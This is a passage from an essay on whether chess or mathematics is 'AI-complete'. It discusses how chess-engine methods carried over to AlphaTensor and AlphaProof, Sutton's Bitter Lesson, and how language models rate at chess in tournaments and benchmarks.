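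Chow had also asked for a "ladder" of increasingly challenging games, so that researchers would know what to work on once Go was no longer a challenge. Shipman's list of tasks he ranked above Go was an early answer, though he admitted that translation and letter recognition were games only in a restricted sense, because the opponent's moves do not affect one's own. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has the same limitation, because each game is for one player. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

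ARC-AGI-3 cannot test Chow's conjecture, which is about two-player games. He also wanted games that are easy to play but as hard to master as original mathematics, whereas people can easily solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. However, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, which a harder board game would not. A programmer can spend years building a program for Go or Arimaa, but specialised methods like those that won at chess are much less useful when the game is unfamiliar.

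## Whether chess skill and general ability carry over to each other

By Chow's definition, chess is AI-complete only if the methods that master it carry over to everything else that requires intelligence. Chess programmers have had methods that can beat the world champion since 1997, so one can check where else those methods have worked. One can now also test whether general ability carries over to chess, because people have made general-purpose AI systems play it.

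### Alpha-beta outside games

Alpha-beta carried over to checkers, Othello, shogi and Arimaa, all games in which two players with opposite aims take turns. Most problems outside games have no opponent, so only part of the method applies to them, the rule that one can drop an option as soon as it provably cannot beat the best one found so far. For example, if a dispatcher has found a delivery route of 90 kilometres, a partly planned route that has already reached 95 is not worth finishing, whatever the order of the remaining stops. Operations researchers published a method based on this rule, later called "branch and bound", in 1960, so it did not come from champion chess programs.

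Iterative deepening was more useful elsewhere. In 1985 the computer scientist Richard Korf combined it with an estimate of the number of moves remaining to find the shortest solutions of the 15-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a square frame. Hand-written evaluation functions did not transfer to other problems at all, because they scored features specific to chess, such as isolated pawns.

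### Algorithms and proofs as games

AlphaZero's combination of learning and search has also been applied outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that computer graphics and neural networks depend on. The school method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a program can divide large matrices into blocks and apply Strassen's method again inside each block.

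DeepMind turned the search for such tricks into a game for one player. The starting position is a three-dimensional array T. Its entry T(i, j, k) is 1 if the product of number i in the first matrix and number j in the second belongs in number k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. For 2-by-2 matrices the array has 64 entries, eight of which are 1. A move consists of three short lists of whole numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts u(i) · v(j) · w(k) from every entry. The player has to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. A game that takes R moves gives

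T(i, j, k) = Σ u_r(i) · v_r(j) · w_r(k)

where the sum runs over the moves r = 1 to R. This is a complete recipe with R multiplications. In each one, u and v specify which numbers to combine before multiplying, and w specifies where to add the product.

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. Within days, two mathematicians improved another of its records without using a neural network.

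AlphaTensor took its training loop and search from chess AI, but it also needed practice problems. DeepMind made them by adding up randomly chosen moves, which produces an array with a known solution. A position also allows more than 10^12 moves, so the network samples moves instead of scoring them all.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, treats proof as a game. A position is the list of goals, or statements left to prove, written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A move is an instruction such as "use induction on n". Lean either rejects the instruction or returns a new list of goals, and the program wins when the list is empty. One move can split a goal into several, and the program must then prove them all.

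Self-play in chess automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, but theorem proving has no opponent, so someone has to provide problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or refute them. For the hardest problems, it also trained on many variations of the problem itself.

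At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 points and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

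If the claim that chess is AI-complete means that every method of mastering chess also produces general ability, Deep Blue is still a counterexample, even if a later method carries over better to other tasks.

AlphaProof is evidence that some method of mastering chess could also lead to general intelligence, because AlphaZero's method became a large part of a system that proves olympiad problems. But AlphaProof also needed Lean, a stock of problems and a language model trained on human mathematics, none of which AlphaZero's method provides. That method has therefore not yet been shown to lead to general intelligence.

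### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that search and learning, general methods which can use ever more computation, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers resist this lesson because their own knowledge helps in the short term, but he thinks that it later holds progress back. His first piece of evidence is the history of chess programs. He recalls that researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess "were not good losers" in 1997, and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play.

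If Sutton is right, Chow's forecast that chess needed no significant new ideas was one case of a general rule. The record of chess engines supports Sutton in the long run, since a learned network replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but this didn't happen until 2024. Deep Blue's designers chose to add chess knowledge rather than make the machine faster, and hand-written knowledge kept improving engines for more than twenty years after the 1997 match. Sutton himself notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue.

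One can object that chess was unusually well suited to general methods. Its rules are exact, so a program knows which position follows each move, and the twelfth ply of a line is as certain as the first. If a business planner predicts the result of each step correctly nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, the planner will be right about a whole twelve-step line only 28 per cent of the time, which makes searching deeper much less useful.

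Chess players also see the whole position. Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind added poker and the deception game Werewolf to its tests of language models because people make real decisions without such complete information. Finally, a chess game takes very little computation to simulate. AlphaZero could play millions of games in a few hours, far more than the number of clinical trials anyone could run.

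DeepMind's MuZero weakens the point about exact rules, because it learned to predict the consequences of moves for itself and still matched AlphaZero at chess. However, it had to play a huge number of games to learn this, so it still depended on a simulator that took little compute to run.

Sutton could also answer with his examples of speech recognition and computer vision, where statistical learning won without exact rules by using large collections of recordings and pictures. The objection therefore applies much more to search than to learning. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof fit this pattern, because DeepMind could use search only after turning each problem into a game with exact rules and automatic checking. So the losing chess researchers were largely right that brute-force search was not a general strategy, even though it was the right one for chess.

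### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models are the most general AI systems available, and their developers did not build them for chess. They learn to continue text, and companies then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight of them.

Pinhata's (2025) *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* reports that all four first-round matches in the Kaggle Game Arena exhibition ended 4–0. xAI's Grok 4 looked like the strongest player until the last day. OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games, including the final against Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as saying the company had "spent almost no effort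 on chess". The Spectator's chess column found that the models' openings often made sense, presumably because they had learned them from human writing, but that serious errors came later.

The knockout was mainly an exhibition. The actual ranking comes from matches in which every model plays every other, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains. After more than 40 matches per pairing, Kaggle estimated human-scale ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models received only text and had no tools. By comparison, an engine needs an estimated rating of at least 3000 to enter the main engine championship.

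Language models did worse in other tests. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves, but not the earlier moves of the game. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 per cent of their games on average. They lost 72 per cent of their games by failing to give a valid answer within the allowed number of attempts, even though they could ask for the list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, won 45 per cent, and o3 at medium effort won every game.

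Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against a commercial engine set to beginner levels. They rated o3 at 758 on chess.com's scale, only slightly above the site's average and more than 900 points below Kaggle's estimate. The scales differ, and this version of o3 used low reasoning effort, but the conditions evidently matter a great deal.

A language model's low chess rating may reflect trouble with the answer format as well as bad chess. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked Maia-1100, a small network that imitates people rated about 1100, above every other player. But the program that ran the games could not read 51 per cent of o3's answers in one mode of play and 7 per cent in another. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that 14.4 per cent of Claude Opus's moves were not in valid chess notation, compared with 0.07 per cent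 for GPT-4o.

### The models of 2026

Newer models play much better. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2* rates them from their games against each other and against engines with fixed ratings. A model receives the position and all previous moves, and has no time limit. It may try again after one illegal move, but a second illegal move loses the game. These are some of the ratings in mid-November 2026.

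| Player | Estimated rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, an engine | 2357 | Fixed | 64 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
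| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Random mover | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |

The best language model is now roughly as strong as Belle was in 1983. The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to about 2130 on the international scale, but that rating is based on 13 games, so the margin of error is wide and the model may even be as good as Eubos. Astra's rating is more certain. It is 361 points below that of Eubos, so Astra would be expected to score about 11 per cent of the points in a match between them. Eubos is a weak engine by modern standards, and it had only 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Even the tiny engine ice4 has a far higher rating, though on a scale that is not directly comparable.

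Chess strength does not closely follow general ability, even among language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, plays chess far better than GPT-5.5, from 2026, which is much more capable at almost everything else. The older model only continues text, and its training data probably contained many records of chess games.

Illegal moves also distort the scale. The random mover won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, and since it very rarely checkmates anyone, most of those wins must have come from opponents making illegal moves. If errors were independent, Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of 40-move games, and GPT-5.5 in about 68 per cent.

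A different benchmark rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1149, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by the language model Claude. A machine-written summary is weak evidence, but a gap of around 1,000 points is another reason to be cautious about any single figure.

Puzzles avoid some of these problems, because a model has to find only one move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 new positions in which Stockfish rates one move as clearly best. When the test appeared in December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40 per cent. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75 per cent. The models' low scores show that losing track during a long game is not their only weakness. Epoch AI ran a revised version on newer models in October 2026 and no longer shows the old scores.

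A language model can play far better with a chess engine inside it. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela, and rated it at 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that the network alone rates 2987, while the language model alone rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The language model learned to put the network's judgement into words, but that judgement did not come from general ability.

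Hofstadter imagined a champion chess program that would rather talk about poetry. The programs that now play at champion level cannot talk at all, though a separate program can talk about poetry and plays chess like a good amateur.

### Whether mathematics is AI-complete

Chow named first-rate, original mathematics as one of two candidates for an AI-complete problem. Chow accepted it only for the sake of argument and called it somewhat more controversial than great novels, because mathematics seems a more limited subject. When OpenAI launched its language model Astra in September 2026, it presented two results on the gaps between prime numbers among the model's advances in mathematics. If those results count as original research, a system that can do research mathematics would probably still lose at chess to a small dedicated program.

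Mathematics and chess need not draw on a single quantity of intelligence, so a language model can be good at one and poor at the other. In mathematics, a model can make a hundred attempts and keep the one that works. In a chess game, it must commit to forty or more moves in a row, and one mistake can lose the game. A small chess engine also examines millions of positions while a language model writes out a few lines of play. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train their models on mathematics and programming, but little reason to train them on chess.

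Chow's definition of AI-completeness requires only that the methods for solving one problem carry over to the others, not that the same model solve them all. The methods behind an AI mathematician probably do carry over to chess, in which case Astra's weak play does not count against the AI-completeness of mathematics. A transformer has already learned to play strong blitz chess without search, and a model that can program could write a chess engine if the tests allowed tools. Astra's results show that mathematical ability does not automatically bring chess skill, but not that the builders of such a model would be unable to produce a champion.

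It is also unclear how much original mathematics these systems have produced. OpenAI announced the prime-gap results itself when it launched the model, so the announcement is not an independent check. It also does not meet Hirschorn's criterion on the FOM list, which was publication in a highly ranked journal.

A proof in Lean is a very strong check that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the informal claim, that the result is new, and that it matters.

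Even if a language model's results are correct and important, they do not show that mathematics is AI-complete on the every-method reading, because they come from only one method, which may or may not lead to everything else. A narrow program could still refute the claim. AlphaProof has come closest so far, but people chose the problems it solved, and original mathematicians also have to decide what is worth proving. If a successor learned to make that choice using methods that didn't help with writing novels, it would show that mathematics, like chess, is not AI-complete.
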